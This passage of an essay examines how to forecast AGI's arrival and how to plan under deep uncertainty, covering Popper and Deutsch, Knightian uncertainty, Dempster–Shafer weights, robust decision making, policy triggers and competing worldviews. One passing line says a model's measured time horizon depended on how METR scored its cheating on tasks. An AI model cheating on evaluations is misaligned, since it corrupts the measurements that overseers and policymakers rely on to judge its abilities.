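People also forecast rates of discovery without knowing what the discoveries will be. A patent office can plan for next year's applications even though many of the inventions don't exist yet. Suppose mathematicians solve, on average, 5% of the remaining problems on a list of famous open problems each year. If the problems are about equally hard, the chance that they will solve a particular one within ten years is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, and we can calculate this without knowing the proof. Similarly, the compute that language models need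 has fallen fairly steadily as algorithms have improved, even though researchers could not have described most of the improvements beforehand.

This reply has two weaknesses. AGI is a single achievement, not one of a hundred similar problems, so a forecaster who wants a rate must again choose a reference class. The reply also works only for discoveries that people can name in advance. In 1900 a forecaster could have given a probability for powered flight, which inventors were already attempting, but she would probably not have thought to give one for nuclear power. AGI is more like flight, since researchers have pursued something like it since 1956.

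Predicting what happens after AGI is more like predicting nuclear power, because it depends on ideas that people and machines have not yet had, including political ones. Popper's argument therefore weakens detailed stories about the world after AGI more than it weakens a probability estimate for AGI's arrival.

Masrani also objects that a probability not based on measurements only reports how confident someone feels. Ord had started from the expert community's view that AI had a roughly even chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines replying, as another expert, that the chance is 0.00001%. In the same imagined exchange, a heckler claims to be the greatest expert of all and puts the chance at more than a thousand times Ord's figure, or over 50,000%. Masrani argues that nobody learns anything from this exchange because the speakers offer numbers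 instead of arguments.

Mauricio replied that superforecasters have done better than chance on questions about unprecedented events. Masrani looked at a similar record, the blogger Scott Alexander's predictions for 2019. Of the 37 that Alexander thought 80% likely, 31 came true, as did 16 of the 17 that he thought 90% likely. Masrani said this record measures Alexander's sense of certainty, which a few hundred questions from a pub quiz book could have measured too. He said it doesn't reveal any objective probability in the future itself, because the next ten years will happen only once.

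He may be right about objective probabilities, but a planner doesn't need them. If the events that Alexander calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, she can rely on his next 80% forecast. But nobody knows whether a record like Alexander's carries over to questions that take decades to settle, as the arrival of AGI may. This is a practical doubt about the evidence, and more evidence could reduce it, so it doesn't prove that the question has no answer.

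### Whether AGI needs a new explanation

Popper's argument applies to AGI only if something important remains to be discovered. Deutsch's 2012 essay "Creative Blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in a shorter version, argues that something does. Deutsch uses "AGI" to mean an AI with every cognitive ability that people have, above all the ability to create new explanations. This is a stricter definition than AI that does most economically valuable work, and he holds that such an AGI would be a person with rights.

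He is sure that such a machine is possible, because the laws of physics imply that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object, including a brain. Yet he thought the field had made no progress in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been. He blamed a mistaken philosophy. Researchers thought of a mind as a device that turns experiences and rewards into ideas, whereas he thought it creates ideas by guessing and then criticising the guesses. He argued that until someone explains how people do this, programmers cannot even specify what an AGI has to do.

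Deutsch also gave a reason to think the answer might be short. Humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so the information that accounts for this must lie in the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He found it plausible that a single idea separates us from AGI, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever".

This makes his view a poor argument for long timelines. If nobody can predict the missing idea, we can't rule out that someone will have it next month. Deutsch and Siskin's summary of one of his talks, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, includes the claims that AGI is inevitable and that there is no sign that it is imminent. Calling AGI inevitable sounds much like a prophecy, and the lack of signs offers little reassurance if one idea could be enough.

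Deutsch's admirers add that language models only rearrange what people have already written, so making them larger will never produce a creative mind. Deutsch himself is more careful. In *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024), he discussed the saying that creativity is just mixing things together, and said that only the word "just" is false. He compared creativity to evolution. A pterodactyl's ability to fly was new, not hidden in its flightless ancestors, although it arose through many small changes, none of which was remarkable alone.

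This comparison weakens Deutsch's claim that philosophy has to come first. Evolution produced flight, and later human creativity, without a theory of either. Developers likewise create a neural network's abilities by adjusting the network automatically, over and over, and keeping the changes that improve its results, rather than by writing the abilities by hand. They might therefore also produce a mind that they don't understand. Deutsch says evolution is millions of times slower than thought and can move only by small steps that keep the organism alive, while people can use explanations to make larger leaps. That is a reason to expect a blind search to take a very long time, but it doesn't show that the search must fail, because evolution did produce people who can make such leaps.

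Human evolution shows that some search process can find creativity, but not that training on text and mathematics problems will find it with the computers we have. Nobody knows whether scaling up known methods is enough to reach AGI. If it is, the most important knowledge already exists, and a forecast about chips and money is the kind of conditional prediction that Popper allowed. His argument therefore supports the view that AGI dates are unpredictable only to the extent that we already believe AGI needs a new idea.

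### New mathematics from machines

The mathematical results of 2026 are the best available test of the claim that these systems cannot create. Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 is weak evidence, because the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers. The two Erdős problems that Astra has reportedly settled are better evidence, since nobody had solved them before. The claim that an unreleased OpenAI model has solved several hundred other open problems is harder to assess. Mathematicians can check a published proof whoever found it, but checking hundreds takes a long time, and outsiders cannot see how the model found the proofs or how much people helped.

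Even two correct solutions are new knowledge, which is a problem for the view that these models can only repeat what they have read. Many sceptics can answer that mathematics is a special case because a computer can check the work. Deutsch can make less use of this answer, since he told Naval that mathematics differs from physics or psychology in its subject matter, but that our minds create knowledge about all of them in the same way.

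He could still say that a machine may achieve by some other method what people achieve through creativity, as chess programs did. But when developers train a model on problems with checkable answers, the model makes many attempts and a checker rejects the failures, which is a crude form of the conjecture and criticism Popper described. A critical rationalist can fairly reply that people chose the problems and built the checker, so the model didn't have to decide what was worth explaining or what would count as a mistake.

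METR's findings from November fit that reply, since public models failed to design useful tests of AI and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to what Deutsch means by creating and criticising explanations than a proof is. But METR used only a few tasks and graded them partly by its own judgement, and newer models may do better.

The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch accepted a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. If a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had found the answer, Deutsch would take this as convincing evidence of general intelligence. In his view, thinking consists mainly of choosing one's motivations, and people show that they are general intelligences by telling the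 story of their choices. Nothing in these reports about Astra meets this standard, because other people had posed the problems.

Deutsch's standard may be too high for planning, though. A system that never chooses its own problems could still solve most of the problems that employers pay people to solve. It would then be AGI in the economic sense but not in Deutsch's, and governments would still have to deal with its effects on jobs and security.

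### Choosing by criticism

Masrani recommends that people make decisions without probabilities by thinking of possible actions, criticising each as hard as they can, inventing new ones, and choosing whichever best survives the criticism. When a friend asked him whether to quit his job, Masrani asked why he wanted to leave, and whether part-time work or a leave of absence was possible, instead of comparing the expected value of staying and leaving. He thinks the most important part of a decision is creating the options, which has to happen before any calculation can begin.

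He applies the same method to AI risk. He was at first inclined to do nothing about it, but Yudkowsky, Alexander and others successfully criticised that position, so he now thinks devoting time and money to the problem is the easiest choice to defend. He doesn't give a probability of catastrophe, but he reached the same priority as many people who do.

The method is less helpful when several options survive criticism. Masrani advises criticising until only one is left, but a funder with a fixed budget may have two good grants to choose between, one useful only if AGI comes soon and another that takes longer to produce results. The best criticism of the first grant is that AGI may not come soon, and she cannot judge how serious that criticism is without some idea of how likely AGI is to come soon.

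## Deciding without an agreed probability

A funder choosing between two grants may have to decide before anyone can tell her how likely AGI is to arrive soon. Economists and policy analysts studied such decisions long before they thought about AGI, and some of their methods don't require settling on a single probability.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished risk from uncertainty. A person faces risk when he knows how outcomes are spread across a group of similar cases, and uncertainty when he doesn't. A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst, but he knows roughly what share will, so he can treat the loss as a regular cost. A manufacturer considering a much larger factory has no such figure. Knight thought decisions like this were too unusual for statistics to help much, so the manufacturer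 has to make his own estimate and judge how good it is.

Knight accepted that his distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to how someone should act in a single case. If a man knows that an urn contains red and black balls but not how many of each, he has to bet as if the chances were equal. In a passage quoted by Mises Wire, Milton Friedman rejected the distinction altogether. He thought economists could treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event".

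In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, described choices that don't fit Friedman's account. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, which suggests they think fewer than half the balls in the unknown urn are red. But they would also rather bet on black from the known urn, which suggests they think fewer than half the balls in the unknown urn are black. No single probability fits both choices. Either these people are making a mistake, or it is reasonable to care how well one knows a probability as well as how high it is.

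Deep uncertainty means that the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. Knight's manufacturer decides alone and knows that he wants a profit. *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) describes planners who are also unsure how the system they are trying to improve will change and what people will want from it later. Planning for AGI involves deep uncertainty too. Erdil and Cotra disagreed about whether a compute-based model was any good, and officials who agreed on a date could still disagree about what a policy would achieve.

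### Whether guesses should guide policy

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can't reasonably reject. In their view, a forecaster could try to provide one through induction, deduction or subjective judgement.

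Induction means estimating a probability by counting past cases, as car insurers do. AI has never caused an extinction, so there are no direct cases to count. Narayanan and Kapoor think the proposed substitutes, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Deduction means calculating the answer from a theory. This partly works for asteroids, because scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones and work out how big an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

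That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which a sceptic has no particular reason to share. In the Forecasting Research Institute's persuasion tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record reveals almost nothing about how she handles very small probabilities, so it gives little reason to trust her on them. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scored better. The 1% floor affects only one question in a hundred and barely changes the expected score on those, so luck on the other questions hides the difference.

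This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the trillion comes from giving the forecasters different questions, most of which are not about rare events. Suppose instead that someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance is one in a million. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened, so a few hundred questions would probably show that her estimates were too high. It is harder to find hundreds of events similar enough to extinction for the test to be informative.

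Only part of this argument applies to AGI's arrival. The objection to theory applies, since Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of a weak deduction is the assumption that AGI will need about as much computation as a brain. The objection about past cases is weaker here because, although nobody has built AGI before, AI has passed many lesser milestones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who has predicted these well will probably predict later ones well. The argument about tiny probabilities hardly matters, because most forecasts put the chance of AGI within the next fifteen years well above 1%.

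Forecasts of AGI also depend on how the question defines it, which is less of a problem for forecasts of extinction. When Narayanan and Kapoor were writing, Metaculus users put the chance of machines reaching parity with humans before 2040 at 96%. They agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science.

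How much justification a government owes depends on the policy. A ban on releasing open models would take something away from people who doubt that AGI is near, so they could demand a strong argument for it. Hiring staff to test AI systems needs much less justification. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Both points seem right. Judging policies only by how they perform when the risk is negligible will favour those designed for a low risk.

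Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied that people who give up numbers still make forecasts, using phrases like "very unlikely" that readers interpret very differently. She also values numbers for tracking changes of opinion. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. On 11 February 2022 they raised it to 70%, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. The invasion began thirteen days later. This is a good example of how a crowd can forecast events a few months away, but it doesn't show how well a crowd can forecast events decades away.

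One of Hickman's examples shows, perhaps unintentionally, that using numbers makes inconsistent beliefs easier to detect. She imagines a person who assigns a one in a million chance to AI-caused extinction and a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. After such an attack, the person raises the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of having good reason to believe one in a thousand already implies an extinction probability of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the original estimate. The person's numbers are therefore incoherent, and nobody could have caught the mistake if the person had only moved from "very unlikely" to "unlikely".

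Hickman and her opponents can both be right, because a probability estimate can help an analyst think and still be a poor reason to restrict people who don't accept it.

A more basic reply is that nobody can avoid probabilities, because every decision implies one. The funder from earlier is choosing between a short-timeline grant, which does 4 units of good if AGI comes soon and none otherwise, and an all-purpose grant, which does 1 unit either way. The short-timeline grant does more good on average if the chance that AGI comes soon is above 25%. If she picks the all-purpose grant, she is acting as if the chance were lower, however uncertain she says she is.

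This is true if she wants to do as much good as possible on average, but she only has to decide whether her credence is above or below 25%. Her choice fits a credence of 1% as well as one of 24%.

The reply has more force when someone makes several decisions. Suppose a government funds a programme that returns three times its cost if AGI comes soon, and rejects another that would return ten times its cost in the same case. Neither returns anything otherwise. Funding the first makes sense only if the probability is above 33%, and rejecting the second only if it is below 10%. Moving the money to the second programme would do at least as much good whatever the probability is, so even officials who refuse to estimate it should check that their decisions are consistent.

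### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes that experts report their ignorance separately instead of including it in one number. The brief, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory.

If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have one. But you know of only one star on six sides, so your evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls your belief. You know that only two sides are blank, so as many as four could have stars, and the plausibility of a star is 4/6.

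For a claim about AGI, an expert divides a total weight of 1 between evidence for the claim, evidence against it, and "cannot say":

Belief = weight for

Plausibility = 1 − weight against = weight for + weight on "cannot say"

Suppose an adviser puts a weight of 0.3 on "AGI by 2035", 0.2 on "not by 2035" and 0.5 on "cannot say". The belief in AGI by 2035 is 0.3, and its plausibility is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the short-timeline grant yields 4 units when AGI arrives by 2035 and none otherwise, it is worth at least 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 units and at most 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. Even the minimum exceeds the all-purpose grant's 1 unit, so the funder can choose without deciding how to treat the 0.5 on "cannot say".

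Another adviser gives weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Belief is now 0.1 and plausibility is 0.6, so the short-timeline grant is worth between 0.4 and 2.4 units. The interval is too wide to settle the choice, and Lohn offers no decision rule for such cases. A cautious funder could use the low figure and pick the all-purpose grant, while a more hopeful one could use the high figure and pick the short-timeline grant.

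She could also turn the weights back into a probability. Lohn does this by dividing the weight for the claim by the total weight for and against it, which gives 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%, and favours the all-purpose grant. Splitting the "cannot say" weight evenly gives 0.1 + 0.25, or 35%, and favours the short-timeline grant. The evidence is the same in both cases, so her choice of grant depends entirely on which convention she uses for the "cannot say" weight.

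Combining the two advisers' weights raises the same difficulty. An analyst multiplies each of one adviser's weights by each of the other's. If one weight is for "by 2035" and the other is for "by 2035" or "cannot say", their product counts in favour of AGI by 2035. If one is for "by 2035" and the other is for "not by 2035", their product counts as conflict. The total conflict is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.14. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the other weights, while Yager's rule adds it to "cannot say".

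| Rule | Belief in AGI by 2035 | Plausibility | Value of the short-timeline grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's | 0.27 | 0.56 | 1.07 to 2.23 |
| Yager's | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.92 to 2.48 |

With Dempster's rule the short-timeline grant wins even at the low end, but with Yager's rule the funder still can't tell. (These are new calculations, with made-up weights.)

Lohn acknowledges that combining evidence can also give paradoxical results. A well-known example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh can be adapted to AGI dates. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that AGI will arrive before 2030, another is 99% sure that it won't arrive before 2100, and each gives the remaining 1% to the 2040s. Dempster's rule concludes that AGI will certainly arrive in the 2040s, because that is the only period both experts allow, even though both thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule puts almost all the weight on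 "cannot say", which is sensible but doesn't help a planner.

Both rules also assume that the experts have separate evidence. If two advisers had each relied on METR's report about Anthropic, the rules would in effect count that report twice. Lohn suggests a kind of averaging instead for experts who interpret the same evidence differently.

The method seems more useful for understanding a disagreement than for making a decision. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study, the sceptics put the chance of catastrophe at around 0.1% and the worried group at around 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same belief in catastrophe. If each gave a weight of 0.0005 to the case for it, while the sceptics gave 0.4995 to the case against and the worried group only 0.0015, Lohn's formula would produce those probabilities. The groups would then disagree only about the case against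 catastrophe and how much remains unknown. The participants' stated reasons suggest that their beliefs in catastrophe did differ, but a single probability from each person could not have shown whether they did. Lohn therefore wants officials to also ask experts how strong the evidence is for an outcome and how strong it is against.

A claim that nobody has investigated has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, so a high plausibility may only mean that nobody has looked for counter-evidence. This calls for care because Lohn expects that alarmingly high plausibilities may lead governments to do more about AI.

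Richard Ngo recommends a similar three-way answer in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, with one share for "Knightian uncertainty", meaning flaws or gaps in a person's model that she can't identify. He would base that share on how long she has studied the subject and how many successful predictions she has made. But he thinks its size often makes little difference to what people should do, because it is hard to plan for something they can't imagine. Someone who makes the share very large should put more effort into preparing for surprises, which is closer to the purpose of the next method.

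### Testing plans against many futures

In robust decision making, analysts start with plans and look for the conditions under which those plans fail. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) describes using computers to test strategies against a very large number of plausible futures and then identify the scenarios that matter for policy. The approach came out of work at RAND on sustainable development and other long-range problems. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes ask how people can choose actions today that will serve their long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring.

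An analyst needs a list of plans, a range for each uncertain quantity, a measure of success, and a model that estimates how well each plan does in each future. She runs the model on every combination of plan and future and looks for what the failures have in common. She then changes a plan to fix its weaknesses and tests it again.

The table gives an example, with invented scores, of a government deciding how to prepare for AGI. A plan's regret in a given future is how far its score falls below that of the best plan for that future, and the last column shows each plan's largest regret.

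| Plan | AGI in 2029, hiring is fast | AGI in 2029, hiring is slow | AGI in 2038 | AGI in 2055 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency programme now | 10 | 10 | 4 | −4 | 10 |
| Wait for clearer evidence | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Small testing team now, expand later | 7 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Small team, with expansion arranged in advance | 6 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The analyst's test with slow hiring shows that the small team is a worse compromise than it first appeared. Its score falls to 1 if AGI comes in 2029 and the government can't recruit enough people in time. Officials can do something about hiring, though they can't choose when AGI arrives. Arranging the expansion in advance lowers the score by 1 unit in most futures but greatly reduces the worst regret.

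One decision rule that can go with this method is to choose the plan with the smallest maximum regret. Another is to choose a plan that does acceptably well in as many futures as possible. If the government needs a score of at least 3 in every future, only the plan with the prearranged expansion qualifies.

Neither rule avoids probabilities completely. Suppose the officials think AGI in 2029 is too far-fetched to include. Without those two columns, waiting has the smallest maximum regret, at 1. By dropping the columns, the officials have given AGI in 2029 a probability of zero, though they never wrote one down. Counting the futures in which a plan succeeds has a similar problem. If the computer draws arrival dates evenly from 2027 to 2076, a fifth of its futures will have AGI before 2037, so the count assumes a 20% chance of that.

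Regret can also depend on plans that nobody would adopt. Suppose someone adds a plan to ban all AI development, which scores 20 if AGI would otherwise have come in 2029 and −20 in the later futures. The ban has the largest regret of any plan, but it raises the best available score for 2029. As a result, the largest regret of the plan with the prearranged expansion rises to 14, while the emergency programme's stays at 10. The rule now selects the emergency programme, even though the government has learned nothing new about AGI or either of these two plans.

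The more serious limitation for AGI is that nobody has a tested model of how much a team of AI testers would reduce the harm from it. A water authority, by contrast, can simulate how a reservoir would cope with a drought, because engineers understand reservoirs. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) recommends the method for climate policy, where researchers also have detailed physical models. An analyst of AGI plans can vary the scores to see which ones matter, but this won't reveal a way for a plan to fail if the model leaves it out.

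Sarma and colleagues suggest, without a formal model, investments that should be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. These include technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. Such preparations would be needed most if the shortest forecasts are right, but Sarma and colleagues admit that many of them wouldn't be ready in time.

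A common argument is that governments should prepare for early AGI because preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues accept part of this argument but point out that it can justify almost any amount of spending. Poorly designed rules can also protect large companies from competition and discourage research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued, but any comparison of preparing too little with preparing too much should include them.

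### Scenarios with stated triggers

A government that can't produce such a table can still plan with a few scenarios. Sarma and colleagues compare this to defence planning, where officials prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because the consequences would be so large. For AGI, planners would write a few scenarios that differ in timing, prepare a response to each, and choose indicators of which one was becoming more likely. They would reconsider the plan, or switch to another, when an indicator crossed a level set beforehand.

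They propose two such triggers: AI completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would call for a review of any plan that assumed AGI was far off.

Different policies should respond to different signs. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a security problem as soon as it exists, so officials need to test models before release. For jobs policy, governments can mostly wait for measurable effects on employment and wages. But retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to legislate and set up, so a government that waits for mass layoffs before building them will be too late.

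Stating triggers in advance partly answers Yudkowsky's worry that people will explain away every sign of AGI, but they can still argue about whether a trigger has been met. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was either well below or far above the trigger of a two-week project (80 working hours), depending on how METR scored its cheating. The trigger for AI research is just as ambiguous, because officials could disagree about whether AI that mainly assists researchers, as at Anthropic, is automating their work.

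Sarma and colleagues themselves warn against treating triggers as trip wires. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were meant to stay hard for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They would use the signs to organise regular assessments rather than commit governments to particular responses. This is realistic, but it gives up much of what makes a trigger useful, since officials can hold assessments without one. A government could at least commit in advance to a deadline for a decision and name the person who has to make it.

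Planners also reintroduce probabilities when they choose scenarios. Sarma and colleagues want them to focus on scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal and lack adequate preparation. An alien invasion meets the last two criteria, but governments leave it out because they think it is extremely unlikely. Planners include early AGI only because enough people think it is more likely than that.

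Choosing the level of a trigger also requires a forecast, because the warning has to come early enough to act on. Suppose a government needs two years to prepare for AI that can do a month (167 hours) of skilled work. If time horizons double every four months, they will grow 64-fold in that time, so preparation has to start when the horizon is about 2.6 hours. The best models passed that level some time before February 2026, when Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. If horizons double every seven months, they will grow only about 11-fold, and the government can wait until the horizon is about 15 hours. A government choosing its trigger that February would have had to decide which trend to believe before it could tell whether it was already late.

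## Why strategists treat the choice of frame as central

Many strategists think the larger choices about AGI are harder than deciding which trend in time horizons to believe. A government unsure about the trend can wait for a few more measurements, though waiting has drawbacks. For the larger choices, officials and funders have to decide what to fund, regulate or leave alone while the evidence still fits several accounts of where AI is heading, so the account they start with may determine what they do. *Converging Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists report for policymakers, covers three views of AI's trajectory and why their supporters disagree before it turns to global risks.

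These accounts, which strategists often call worldviews, are broader than forecasting methods. They include beliefs about how new technology changes society, so two people can both update by Bayes's theorem and still hold opposite worldviews.

### A dispute about history

Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are more about history than about AI systems. They call those who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely. Like transformationalists, weak skeptics draw long-run curves of technological progress, but they get less dramatic results from them. Strong skeptics think such long-range forecasts are worthless or not worth the effort.

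The best illustration is a long argument between Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data on the growth of complexity Kurzweil used. Kurzweil thinks the data follow an exponential curve, and expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. Modis thinks the data show the middle of an S-curve, and that growth will level off. The two men drew different curves through much the same data, so more facts about computers would not have settled the argument.

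Both kinds of curve have misled people. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams started from the growth of coal production and predicted that progress would become almost infinitely fast by 2025 at the latest. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92%.

Fisher and Severini think everyone with a position on AI's future has to answer three questions, at least implicitly:

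1. Can a machine be intelligent, and could people tell if one was?
2. Over what span of time can anyone sensibly forecast technology?
3. Will technological progress speed up, stay steady or stall?

They hold that science cannot prove any of the answers, but that claim seems too strong. Under an economic definition of AGI, it hardly matters whether a machine can be truly intelligent, because an employer can see whether the work gets done.

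The future pace of progress is also partly an empirical question. In Fisher and Severini's account, it depends on whether innovations outpace the bottlenecks that hold them back. They cite a 2020 paper in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Progress can still stay steady if research effort grows by about 5.5% a year, since 1.055^13 is roughly 2. People can measure whether AI can add effort faster than that. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate is some evidence that it can, though it comes from one company and one year.

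How long a span of time to consider is more a matter of judgement. Kurzweil starts his curve at the Big Bang, while the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to the next ten years. But arguments for short timelines no longer depend on a span as long as Kurzweil's. METR's trend covers about seven years, and a forecaster can extend it by a few doublings without a theory of how civilisation develops.

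Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden, because they need favourable answers to all three questions. Sceptics carry one too, because a plan that assumes AI will change little in the next twenty years also depends on answers to these questions, even if the planner never states them.

Fisher and Severini's most useful warning is that beliefs about history can enter a forecast unnoticed. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's argument and relied on surveys of experts instead. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the surveyors had run. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of these respondents already shared Kurzweil's outlook. If so, the surveys did not provide independent support for it. They don't demonstrate that the respondents shared this outlook, but it is plausible.

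### Types of expert and the policies that go with them

Sarma and colleagues connect worldviews to policies more directly. In their review, drafted mostly by language models, they sort experts into three types. The table splits one type, the paradigm shift advocates, in two.

| Type | What they expect | When | Matching policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Current methods are enough, and AI speeds up its own development | AGI in the late 2020s to early 2030s | Invest in safety urgently and prepare for rapid social change |
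| Paradigm shift advocates, nearer end | Current methods need some important additions | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s | Build capacity steadily and watch key indicators |
| Paradigm shift advocates, sceptical end | Current methods hit fundamental limits | AGI in the 2050s or later | Govern today's narrower AI, avoid overpreparing and fund varied approaches |
| Economic sceptics | AI may improve fast, but the economy adapts slowly | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later | Respond to effects on jobs as they appear |

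The types are simplified, and belonging to one doesn't commit a person to a date. An economic sceptic, for example, could expect AGI in 2028. Sarma and colleagues' main example of a paradigm shift advocate is the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks language models don't understand the world and cannot plan. Yet in 2024 he said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer.

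The policies also depend on more than the dates. Someone whose median estimate for AGI is 2055 might still give it a 10% chance of arriving by 2035. Whether that chance justifies urgent safety work depends on what the work costs and how much harm it would prevent.

Sarma and colleagues identify three cruxes that separate the types. One is whether more compute and data will be enough to reach AGI. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so higher scores will not settle the question. The researchers suggest watching whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar problems and long chains of reasoning. This is a reasonable test, although people can still disagree about which problems count as unfamiliar.

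Another crux is how fast AGI would change the economy. The evidence is mixed, and people's impressions are unreliable. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced software developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, but thought the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now old, and Sarma and colleagues accept that we may learn little from today's adoption figures about systems capable enough to help deploy themselves.

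The remaining crux is how quickly AI will improve after it reaches human level. Sarma and colleagues wanted to know how much of AI research was automated, but most of the data were secret when they wrote in early 2026. METR's report on Anthropic has since provided some of the missing evidence. Sarma and colleagues also warned that automation might only keep research going at its current pace. The report's main figure partly addresses this concern because it measures the pace of improvement.

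Sarma and colleagues then suggest that the disagreement may not be only about the cruxes. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described fields whose members do not yet share standards for what counts as evidence or which questions to ask. If AGI forecasting is such a field, more data may not end its disputes until somebody finds a better way to frame the problem. Sarma and colleagues raise this only as a possibility, and they use Kuhn's terms loosely. They also write of a "Kuhnian crisis", but Kuhn used "crisis" for a field that has shared standards and is losing confidence in them.

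The cruxes count against a strong version of this suggestion. If scaling maximalists and their critics can agree on which results would change their minds, they share at least some standards of evidence.

The suggestion fits the dispute about adoption better. Sarma and colleagues cite ChatGPT's 100 million users within two months as evidence of unusually fast uptake. In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call the same figure irrelevant. They think it counts curious people who tried a famous product, and that two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work around it. They prefer to cite the share of ChatGPT's users who used OpenAI's "thinking" models on any given day, which was less than 1% almost a year after the models' release. The two sides can accept each other's numbers and still disagree about which ones measure adoption.

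### Normal technology and superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their worldview in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to have profound effects, but at about the speed of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Companies have to turn a new ability into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. These steps take time, and better AI doesn't remove the need for them. *AI 2027*, by contrast, forecasts an intelligence explosion well before the wider economy has adapted.

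The two worldviews can lead to opposite policies. Someone who expects superintelligence may want only a few closely supervised developers to have the most powerful models, an approach Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation. They object that it concentrates power and leaves everyone dependent on a few safeguards. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. Releasing open models can increase resilience by giving more defenders access to AI, but it could also make a superintelligence harder to contain. They therefore think a compromise between the worldviews is unlikely to work.

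They also think the worldviews make it hard for the two sides to talk to each other. When the *AI 2027* team asks them to describe 2035 or 2045, they decline, because they think detailed scenarios make sense only to people who already hold the other view. They add that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis, which is about how slowly AI's effects spread.

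A view that is compatible with both results is hard to test. But Narayanan and Kapoor do say that AI achieving recursive self-improvement would count against it. METR's findings fall short of that, since people still run the research at Anthropic.

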